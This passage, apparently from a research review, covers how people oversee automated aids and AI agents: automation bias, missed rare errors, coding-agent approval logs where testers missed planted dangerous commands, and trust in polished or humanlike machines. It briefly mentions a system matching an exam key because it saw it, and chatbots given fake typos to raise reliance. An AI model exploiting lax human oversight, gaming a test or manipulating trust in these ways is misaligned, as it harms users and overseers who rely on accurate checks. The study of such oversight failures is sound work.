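Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) covered the published version of this research, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. They could have done better still by treating each announcement as a reminder to look at the gauges. If they had kept their 83 correct responses on the events the aid handled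 correctly and made no errors on the other 12, they would have scored 95.

The students also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So they could trust the aid less than its performance warranted and still rely on it when it was wrong.

Students who said they had let the aid take over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Students who gave higher estimates of the aid's error rate followed fewer wrong instructions (−0.44), although at one point Skitka's text describes the link with perceived reliability the other way round. The second correlation doesn't necessarily mean that doubt protected students, because someone who spots a wrong instruction will usually reject it and also remember it when estimating how often the aid was wrong.

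In a second study, with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Having a copilot to help watch the instruments, seeing the word "Verify" with every instruction, and being told that they must verify the instructions each made no significant difference to either kind of error. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it didn't reduce misses. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember their training, and they have no such occasion when the aid fails to announce an event.

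### Why people miss what is rare

A person who reviews nearly flawless work is looking for errors that are rarely there. Psychologists have studied this kind of visual search without automation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer is called the prevalence effect.

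One possible cause is a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Suppose each image gives the searcher an impression of how likely it is to contain a tool. We can score this impression so that bags without a tool average 0 and bags with one average 2.95, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The searcher reports a tool when the score is above some threshold. If p is the share of bags that contain a tool, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

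threshold = 2.95 ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ 2.95

When half of the bags contain a tool, the best threshold is 1.48, and the searcher misses 7% of the tools, as Wolfe's participants did. The best threshold rises to 3.03 when only one bag in a hundred contains a tool. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a tool.

| Threshold | Tools missed | False alarms | Total mistakes |
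|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 (best when half the bags contain a tool) | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| 3.03 (best when 1 in 100 does) | 53 | 12 | 65 |

A fully attentive searcher trying to make as few mistakes as possible would therefore miss more than half of the tools, a larger share than Wolfe's participants missed. Minimizing mistakes would be the wrong goal at an airport, because missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for rare targets would be 1.48 again.

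Fading attention may also cause misses. People watching for rare signals often detect fewer of them over time. If the searcher's impressions become less clear, bags with and without tools will be harder to tell apart. A higher threshold also increases misses, but it reduces false alarms, which fading attention may not do.

People may also miss rare targets because they sensibly put less effort into looking for them. Looking at an image for another second is less useful when the image is unlikely to contain a target, just as checking the bookkeeper's system is less useful when it rarely makes errors. If this is the cause, people should search for longer when misses have worse consequences for them.

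The experiments suggest that more than one of these causes contributes. Wolfe's participants gave up quickly when targets were rare, and in 2007 Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses mainly to a shift in threshold. That year, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. Some of the misses had apparently been hasty key presses by people who had become used to answering "no". In later experiments with more difficult images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

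The prevalence effect could also explain the omission errors in Skitka's study. Students with the automated aid had to find only the six events out of 100 that it failed to announce, so the events they had to find were rare. Students without the aid had to find all 100, and they hardly ever missed those same six. Skitka concluded from this comparison that the automated aid caused the errors, but a human assistant who announced the other 94 events might have had the same effect.

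The gauge experiment is harder to explain this way, because the less reliable of the two constant-reliability systems failed three and a half times as often as the other, yet people missed a similar share of its failures. Molloy and Parasuraman's finding that people were more likely to miss a failure late in the session fits fading attention better, though people may also have decided by then that the gauges weren't worth watching.

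### When a miss is complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from how people direct their attention. When people are busy, they attend more to the tasks they do by hand and less to the automated one. When they use a decision aid, they attend to its recommendation and pay less attention to information that could contradict it. Sometimes they look at that information without taking in what it means.

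Parasuraman and Manzey write that experts are vulnerable too, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's second study supports only the weaker claim that training doesn't eliminate the bias, since training there reduced errors of commission by about a third.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers can't infer complacency from missed failures alone. People with several things to watch have to divide their time, and they will miss some failures even on the best schedule. They are complacent only if they look less often than they should.

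In the gauge experiment, a fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognized a fault would catch one in three, about what people with constant automation achieved. To catch 82%, the person would have to glance about every 12 seconds. Whether glancing every 30 seconds is too seldom depends on how serious a missed malfunction is compared with a drifting target or a low fuel tank. The researchers did not specify this, and they told participants to focus on the target and the fuel.

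In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people with variable automation caught more failures than people with constant automation, but did no worse at tracking the target or managing the fuel. People with constant automation probably could also have watched the gauges more closely without any apparent harm to their other tasks. This is good evidence that they looked too rarely, although an experiment with 24 people could have missed a small drop in performance on those tasks.

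Later researchers measured checking directly. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey recorded which readings people opened before they accepted an automated diagnosis, and compared them with the readings needed to confirm it. This method can identify people who check too little even when the aid is right, and people who check everything but still miss the error.

The objection matters more as machines improve, because when the stakes are modest, even a sensible supervisor will seldom check a system that hardly ever fails, and will probably miss a failure when it happens.

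### Programmers and silent defects

Recent work shows that people can check an AI agent's output a lot and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. For each participant, the agent's first attempt was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic tests did not detect, and on the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but they knew the tests covered only basic functions.

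They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In most cases they had done some checking themselves.

| How far participants got | Silent defects (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

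(They fixed the other two defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.)

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect without realizing what it meant.

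Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had resolved the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time was a better indicator, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the tasks where they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking.

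People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough weren't necessarily more careful than those who gave themselves lower ratings.

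Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Resolution rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they were better at recognizing what those checks revealed. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

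A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 defects involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Another reason for caution is that chance or differences between the groups may account for some of the drop. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round resolved 39% of silent defects. If a visible failure sharpened attention only briefly, the rate should return to about this level afterward, but it fell to 9%. The comparison isn't clean, because half of this group's silent defects came in the second round, after a visible failure in the first.

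Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. But lack of effort can't explain every miss, since some people did the work needed to expose a defect and then failed to recognize it.

The agent's code was wrong on four of the six tasks, so the experiment covers silent errors but not rare ones. The bookkeeper, after 300 answers that looked right, has much less reason to be suspicious than these programmers had. Researchers have proposed experiments that would vary how long an AI goes without a mistake before it makes one, but these proposals don't yet provide evidence.

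People who see an AI's mistakes may still judge it on factors other than its error rate. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants railway images in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected. Participants knew that the AI's only job was to find people and that it couldn't judge danger, but their ratings depended most on where the people in the images stood in relation to the tracks. A detector's reputation could therefore depend on whether a person it missed was on a platform or in front of a train.

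## Reactions to polished, humanlike and too-perfect machines

People who call a machine "too perfect" can mean that its almost human face unsettles them, that it seems cold because it never slips up, or that its spotless record makes them wonder whether someone has faked it. Only the third complaint is about accuracy, and most of the research concerns the first two.

### The uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in a 1970 essay, later published in an authorized English translation as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). He drew a curve showing how people's affinity for things changes as those things become more humanlike. An industrial robot, which is little more than an arm, is near the start of the curve, and people feel hardly any affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and legs is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley,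 because people who mistake it for a real hand are shocked by its cold, boneless grip. A healthy person is at the top of the far side.

Mori thought that movement made the hills of the uncanny valley curve higher and the valley deeper. His examples included a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile turned creepy when slowed to half speed. Mori was relying on unmeasured observations and guesses. Four decades later, Gray and Wegner (2012) wrote in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that the few tests of the idea had found only mixed support.

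Neither axis of Mori's graph measures accuracy. An industrial robot may weld more precisely than any worker, but Mori placed it at the harmless end of the curve because it doesn't look human. He mentioned in a footnote that others believe the true appeal of robots is their potential to exceed humans, but he didn't pursue the idea. The bookkeeper's AI system could therefore go from 99% to 100% accuracy without moving along the curve. It would move if its developer gave it a face, or perhaps if it began to write more like a person.

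### Machines that seem to have minds

A machine may also unsettle people because it seems to have a mind. Gray and Wegner distinguished agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. They predicted that people would find a machine unnerving if it seemed to feel, but not if it only seemed to plan.

In one experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, with its lifelike face visible, or from behind, where only wires and electrical parts showed. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wires. People also thought the robot was more capable of feeling when they saw its face, but no more capable of planning.

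The other two experiments used written descriptions, so a strange face couldn't explain the results. In one, 45 people read about a supercomputer. In the other, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read about his mental abilities.

| Description | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Computer like a normal one but much more powerful | 1.22 |
| Computer that can plan and act independently | 1.36 |
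| Computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 1.88 |
| Man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| Man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

The first row is the most relevant to a superhuman advisor. People who read only that the computer was very powerful were almost as calm as the scale allowed. But reading that a computer is powerful is very different from watching it outperform you every day, and nobody in the experiment took advice from it.

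The small difference between the first two rows could be chance, and with about 15 people per description, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of planning. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) did find an effect of planning in online experiments with written descriptions of robots. People found a robot eerier when it was described as able to plan ahead and control itself than when it was described as a mere tool, and eeriest when it was described as able to feel.

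In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same virtual-reality scene, in which two digital characters had an emotional and empathic conversation. Some participants believed that humans controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. The researchers also varied whether the characters supposedly followed a script or acted on their own. People felt significantly more eeriness when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs, but their ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked didn't differ significantly.

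These results suggest that the bookkeeper would be more likely to feel uneasy if her system sympathized with her about a stressful audit than if it got another tax question right.

### Tests with text chatbots

Two student theses have looked for an uncanny valley in conversations with chatbots, and they reached different conclusions. For *The Uncanny Valley*, a master's thesis at MIT, Kishnani (2025) had 60 people chat by text for five minutes. Twenty chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to be "in the uncanny valley", and twenty with the same model instructed to act human. The other twenty chatted with Kishnani without knowing that their partner was a person.

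| Average rating (1 to 5) | "Uncanny" chatbot | Humanlike chatbot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human likeness | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Likeability | 3.37 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.07 | 3.62 | 3.94 |
| Feeling of safety | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Participants who thought it was human | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The ratings don't show an uncanny valley, although Kishnani concluded that it occurs in text. In a valley, liking would fall as human likeness increased and then recover. Here the least humanlike partner was the least liked and the most humanlike was the most liked, as we would expect if liking simply rose with human likeness. To find a dip, the experiment would have needed a plainly mechanical chatbot that people liked better than the "uncanny" one. If the "uncanny" chatbot had unnerved people, we would also expect them to have felt less safe with it, but safety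 ratings were nearly the same for all three partners.

The "uncanny" chatbot may just have been irritating to talk to. It opened one chat by asking what strange thoughts the two of them could exchange, and participants called its language flowery and stiff. Some said its perfect grammar made it seem less human. People who chatted with Kishnani also took formal words such as "albeit" as signs of AI, and 12 of the 20 thought they were talking to a machine. So polished language can make people think a machine wrote it. This might not make them trust the content less, since Logg and colleagues found that people gave identical advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

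Reitter's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots* (2026), varied a chatbot's profile picture rather than its writing. In a first experiment, 83 people rated how human 50 pictures looked, from 0% for an industrial robot to 100% for a healthy person. New participants then chatted with a chatbot that had one of these pictures and rated how much they liked it. A curve that rises, dips and rises again fitted the liking ratings no better than simpler curves. How much participants liked the chatbot was most strongly related to how much they liked what it wrote.

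This isn't strong evidence against Mori either. Reitter used artistic images and left out photographs of real people, so the study may have been missing the top of the scale, where Mori expected liking to recover. A profile picture may also matter little in a short chat. Reitter describes earlier work by Skjuve and colleagues in which a chatbot seemed more uncanny when its messages were more ambiguous. That could also explain why people disliked Kishnani's cryptic chatbot.

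Neither thesis varied how often the chatbot was right, so even a clear uncanny valley effect in both would not have shown whether people avoid accurate advice.

### Errors that make people like a machine more

The idea that flawlessness puts people off comes largely from a 1966 experiment by Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd. Students listened to a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. The candidate answered either nearly all of the difficult questions correctly or fewer than a third, and in some versions he then spilled coffee over himself. The spill made students like the excellent candidate more, which psychologists call the pratfall effect, but it made them like the mediocre candidate less. Aronson and his coauthors suggested that very able people can seem superhuman and distant, and that a blunder makes them seem less so.

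The coffee spill had nothing to do with the quiz, so students who heard it had no reason to think less of the candidate's answers. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, proposed separating blunders that are peripheral to the skill being observed from those that are central to it. For the bookkeeper's system, a clumsy greeting would be a peripheral blunder and a wrong tax rate a central one.

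Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, in *To Err is Robot*, looked for a similar effect with a small humanoid robot, which a hidden researcher controlled. It interviewed 45 people, mostly university students, and then gave them Lego tasks. With 24 of them it made no errors. With the other 21 it made eight:

- It twice fell silent for 15 seconds.
- It interrupted the participant.
- It broke off in the middle of a word.
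- It said the same sentence six times.
- It got stuck repeating the word "yellow".
- It told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor.
- It repeatedly failed to grasp a picture.

People liked the faulty robot more than the flawless one, with average ratings of 4.30 and 3.93 out of 5, but the difference was only just statistically significant. They rated the two about equally intelligent, which makes sense because the faulty robot never gave a wrong answer. It scored lower on human likeness, 1.97 compared with 2.33, though this difference could be chance. We would expect a higher score if its errors had made it likeable by making it seem human. Perhaps people liked it because the errors were funny, since participants often laughed at them.

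Errors in the task itself affect people's opinions differently. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Marco Ragni and others in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made mistakes, people enjoyed themselves more but did worse at the tasks. They also rated the robot less competent and intelligent and, correctly, less reliable.

People's behavior can also differ from their feelings. In a simulated emergency run by Paul Robinette and others, also described by Mirnig and colleagues, people's attitude to a guide robot worsened significantly after its first error, but they were no less likely to follow it the next time. Mirnig and colleagues didn't measure reliance, so we can't infer from their participants' greater liking for the faulty robot whether they would have taken its advice more, less or more wisely.

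A University of Lincoln press release, *Research reveals robot flaws are key to interacting with humans* (Allen, 2015), comes closest to claiming that perfection itself is the problem. It says people are less likely to form successful working relationships with robots that are "too perfect". One of the university's robots sometimes misremembered simple facts, and another showed exaggerated happiness or sadness. Nearly all participants reportedly found the interaction more meaningful when the robots behaved this way, but the release gives no figures. The researchers had companion robots in mind, which are largely meant to be enjoyable, so the result may not apply to advisors that people rely on for accurate facts, such as tax advisors.

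### Typos and their corrections

Typing errors offer a more controlled test because an experimenter can change only one word. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) reports five main studies of customer service and research agents who misspelled a word and then corrected it. The agent wrote "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking" in the live chats, and "esle" for "else" in the other studies. The table shows how human the agent seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

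| Study | Participants | What they experienced | No typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 385 | Live chat with a chatbot | 3.27 | 3.99 |
| 1B | 200 | Live chat with a person | 3.58 | 4.31 |
| 1C | 301 | Screenshot of a greeting | 2.73 | 5.15 |
| 2 | 518 | Live chat with a chatbot | 3.45 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 386 | Greeting that appeared line by line | 3.15 | 4.49 |

In Study 2, an agent that never corrected its typos received an average rating of 3.50, hardly different from the 3.45 for an agent that made none. Bluvstein and colleagues think that a correction makes the agent seem human because it suggests a mind that monitors what it writes and cares how it comes across. In Study 3, a corrected typo raised the rating from 2.53 to 3.25 even among people who knew that the agent was a chatbot. Among people who weren't told what the agent was, the rating rose much more, from 3.14 to 4.97.

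People also expected the agent with the corrected typo to be more helpful in Studies 1C and 3, but the difference was not significant in Study 1A. In a pilot study with 403 people, however, participants predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent who made and corrected typos.

Bluvstein and colleagues report, among their supplementary results, that corrected typos fairly consistently made people more willing to take the agent's recommendation, even though a typo in a greeting carries no information about whether the agent's later answers will be right. If people acted on this willingness, they would rely more on right and wrong recommendations alike. A company could then get customers to rely more on its chatbot by adding corrected typos to the greeting, without making the chatbot more accurate. The researchers say they don't want companies to manipulate customers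 this way.

The effect isn't universal. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, had 228 people book an electric bike through a chatbot. Some of the chatbots made typing errors modeled on those of human typists. The errors didn't make the chatbot seem more human or improve satisfaction with the service, much like the uncorrected typos in Study 2. Judging by their comments, participants blamed the developer rather than the chatbot.

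### When a perfect record should raise suspicion

People can also have good reason to doubt a perfect record, whether or not they like the advisor. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show mathematically that evidence for a claim can become so one-sided that it should lower our confidence, because a hidden fault may have affected all of the evidence. Their examples come from archaeology, the law and tests for prime numbers in cryptography.

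Suppose, for example, that witnesses at a police line-up independently try to pick out a culprit. Each would pick the suspect with probability a if he is guilty and b if he is innocent. But there is a small chance r that the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and then every witness picks him whether he is guilty or not. The chance that all n witnesses pick him is

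if he is guilty: r + (1 − r)aⁿ

if he is innocent: r + (1 − r)bⁿ

The table assumes that a is 0.6, b is 0.1 and r is 0.01, and that before hearing any witness we think the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Chance that the line-up is biased | Chance that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 89.7% |
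| 10 | 77.0% | 61.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 50.1% |

In this example, the first three witnesses to pick the suspect strengthen the case, but each one after that weakens it. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses who are each right 60% of the time would all pick him only about 0.6% of the time, so a biased line-up, though unlikely at first, becomes the better explanation. The chance of guilt then falls back toward its starting point of 50%, which makes the agreement worthless as evidence of guilt but not evidence of innocence.

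The argument depends on the witnesses being fallible. If each were sure to recognize a guilty man, we would expect all ten to identify him. For the same reason, a clean record should make the bookkeeper suspicious only if she has independent grounds to expect some errors.

Suppose a user has seen no errors in 300 answers from an AI system. Before she used it, she thought there was a 1% chance that she couldn't notice its errors at all, and that otherwise she would notice every one. If the system errs once in a thousand answers, it has a 74% chance of getting all 300 right, so the chance that she can't notice its errors rises only to 1.3%. But if reliable outside tests show that it gets one answer in 50 wrong on questions like hers, she should have seen about six mistakes. She would have only a 0.23% chance of seeing none if she could notice them, so the chance that she can't rises to 81%.

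In the second case, she should doubt her own checking. The error rate estimated from the tests is still 2%, and the clean record no longer gives her much reason to think it is lower. She can estimate what share of errors she notices by comparing her record with an outside estimate of the error rate, but not from her record alone.

The argument also applies when several AI systems agree. It isn't odd for five systems to give the same answer to an easy question, but if they all agree on a question that divides tax lawyers, they may have learned the answer from the same source, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. A perfect exam score can be suspicious too. If 2% of the official answers to a 500-question exam are wrong, a truly expert system should disagree with the answer key about ten times, so one that matches it on all 500 has probably seen the key. Chess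 officials use related reasoning when they suspect a player of cheating because the player's moves are too good.

Gunn and colleagues worked out what people should believe but didn't test whether people reason this way. Jones's participants showed no sign of doing so. Those who received feedback accepted an AI's next answer more readily after it had answered all four earlier questions correctly than after a mixed record. But a good advisor could easily get four questions right, so the participants had no reason to be suspicious.

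### Why polished answers seem more accurate

Fluent, detailed writing can make an advisor seem more accurate than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and colleagues had people judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

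A language model can assign a probability to its answer, which serves as an internal measure of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared this measure with people's confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

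A small calibration gap can hide a large discrimination gap. Suppose the model rates one tax answer 60% likely to be right and another 95%, but explains both in the same assured tone. If the bookkeeper is 80% confident in each, her average confidence is only 2.5 percentage points above the model's, but she can't tell which answer to check.

When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This can help only with errors the model is uncertain about. If the model is confident and wrong, reporting its confidence accurately will make the error more convincing.

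Later experiments also suggest that presentation influences people's judgments. Jones's AI was much more persuasive when it could argue, but its conversations offered reasons as well as fluent prose, so wording can't explain the whole effect. Yazan and colleagues' experiment with an emoji-filled chatbot provides clearer evidence, because only the style differed. It also shows that people can overtrust an answer that sounds neither formal nor authoritative.

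### Whether people reject advice for being too accurate

None of these studies shows people rejecting advice because it was too accurate. The experiments on unease varied a machine's face, its writing style or how much it seemed to have a mind. The experiments on whether errors make a machine more likeable mostly measured how people felt about it, and the errors often didn't affect whether its advice was right.

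The experiments that did vary accuracy found the opposite. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment overrode their AI less often when it was more accurate, and participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment bid more for a tool the fewer failures they had seen.

These experiments could still have missed an aversion that sets in only near perfection, because they compared advisors whose accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points. To find it, researchers would need to compare an advisor that is right 98% of the time with one that is always right, using the same wording for both and giving people enough feedback to notice the difference. If people followed the perfect advisor less often, that would be evidence of such an aversion, but researchers would still have to find out whether people disliked its perfection or suspected that something was wrong with the feedback. Gunn and colleagues'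 argument would sometimes justify that suspicion.

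## Usage records, surveys and accidents

Most laboratory sessions last no more than a few hours, but usage logs can show whether people keep checking a machine after months of good results. The most detailed logs come from AI coding agents. By default, an agent asks for permission before an action such as running a command, and the software logs the user's answer.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

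Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through out of habit, but the figure alone can't establish that. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. Users may have their own preferences about the choices in a plan, while a routine command usually doesn't involve such choices.

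To tell habit from good judgment, we need to know how many bad requests people approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Someone who rejected 3% of requests at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so the testers were paying some attention, but not much. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

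The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its own product, in which an automated check replaces most of the requests.

Developers' accounts also suggest that many approval requests get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished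 code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey wasn't representative, and it relied on people's memories of what they did.

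### What changes with experience

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%.

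Anthropic argues that the interruptions suggest a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Without the interruptions, the rise in automatic approval would look like complacency. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support for Anthropic's argument. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect well-calibrated users to intervene less as an agent improves.

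The interruptions could have other causes. Once users turn off step-by-step approval, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval is the default, so some of the change may just be new users finding the setting they prefer.

The people with 750 sessions may also have differed from the others all along. The approval data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken an average of about five a day.

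A count of interruptions also can't show whether they come at the right moments. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100 and the user interrupts 9 of those 100. She may have caught nine of the ten mistakes, or only about one if her interruptions were unrelated to them. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

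Better data could distinguish complacency from skilled supervision. Researchers could follow the same people before and after they turn off manual approval, and check whether they interrupt on turns that later tests show to be faulty. They could also record whether people open the changed files or run their own tests. The most direct method would be to plant errors in the normal work of consenting users and measure whether experienced users miss more of them than less experienced ones.

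Approval logs leave out much of what supervisors do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes four forms of oversight found through interviews: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who gives an agent access only to a disposable copy of a project can sensibly approve everything it does there.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. The paper notes that the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that people examined it less.

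An automated security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new problems per saved line in the agent-written sessions as in the shared ones. This is more consistent with developers checking the agent's code less than with the agent writing better code. However, the agents may have been writing different kinds of software, and such scanners raise false alarms. The developers also weren't passive, since they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns across all sessions.

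### What people say and what they check

In large surveys, many people distrust AI but use it anyway. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Of these, 54% were wary of trusting AI, but 66% used it regularly. About two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

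That last figure needs care because it includes people who said they had done so "rarely". Among students who used AI in their studies, 76% had at some point relied on its output without evaluating it, but 27% had done so rarely and 49% at least sometimes. Neither number measures the share of answers that went unchecked, and the bookkeeper would count as relying on unchecked output if she had skipped one check in 300.

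Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report both complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%) and regular critical engagement with AI (53% compared with 40%). They may choose which answers to check, or training may make them readier to recognize and admit their lapses.

Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more skeptical of AI's safety, security and effects on society than of its technical ability, so much of the distrust isn't about whether answers are right. A person can worry about AI taking jobs and still believe its answer to a question about sales tax. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that those under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, although younger adults use it more.

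In 2025, 80% of software developers surveyed used AI tools, but the share who trusted the tools' accuracy had fallen from 40% to 29%, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that nearly 50,000 developers took part and that 46% said they didn't trust the tools' accuracy. It can be reasonable to use a tool you distrust if you can test what it produces, as programmers often can.

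Many people say they verify AI answers, but browsing records show few clicks on the cited sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them, and many said they verified them, especially on health or politics. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Many of those answers probably weren't worth checking, and people may have checked some of them elsewhere.

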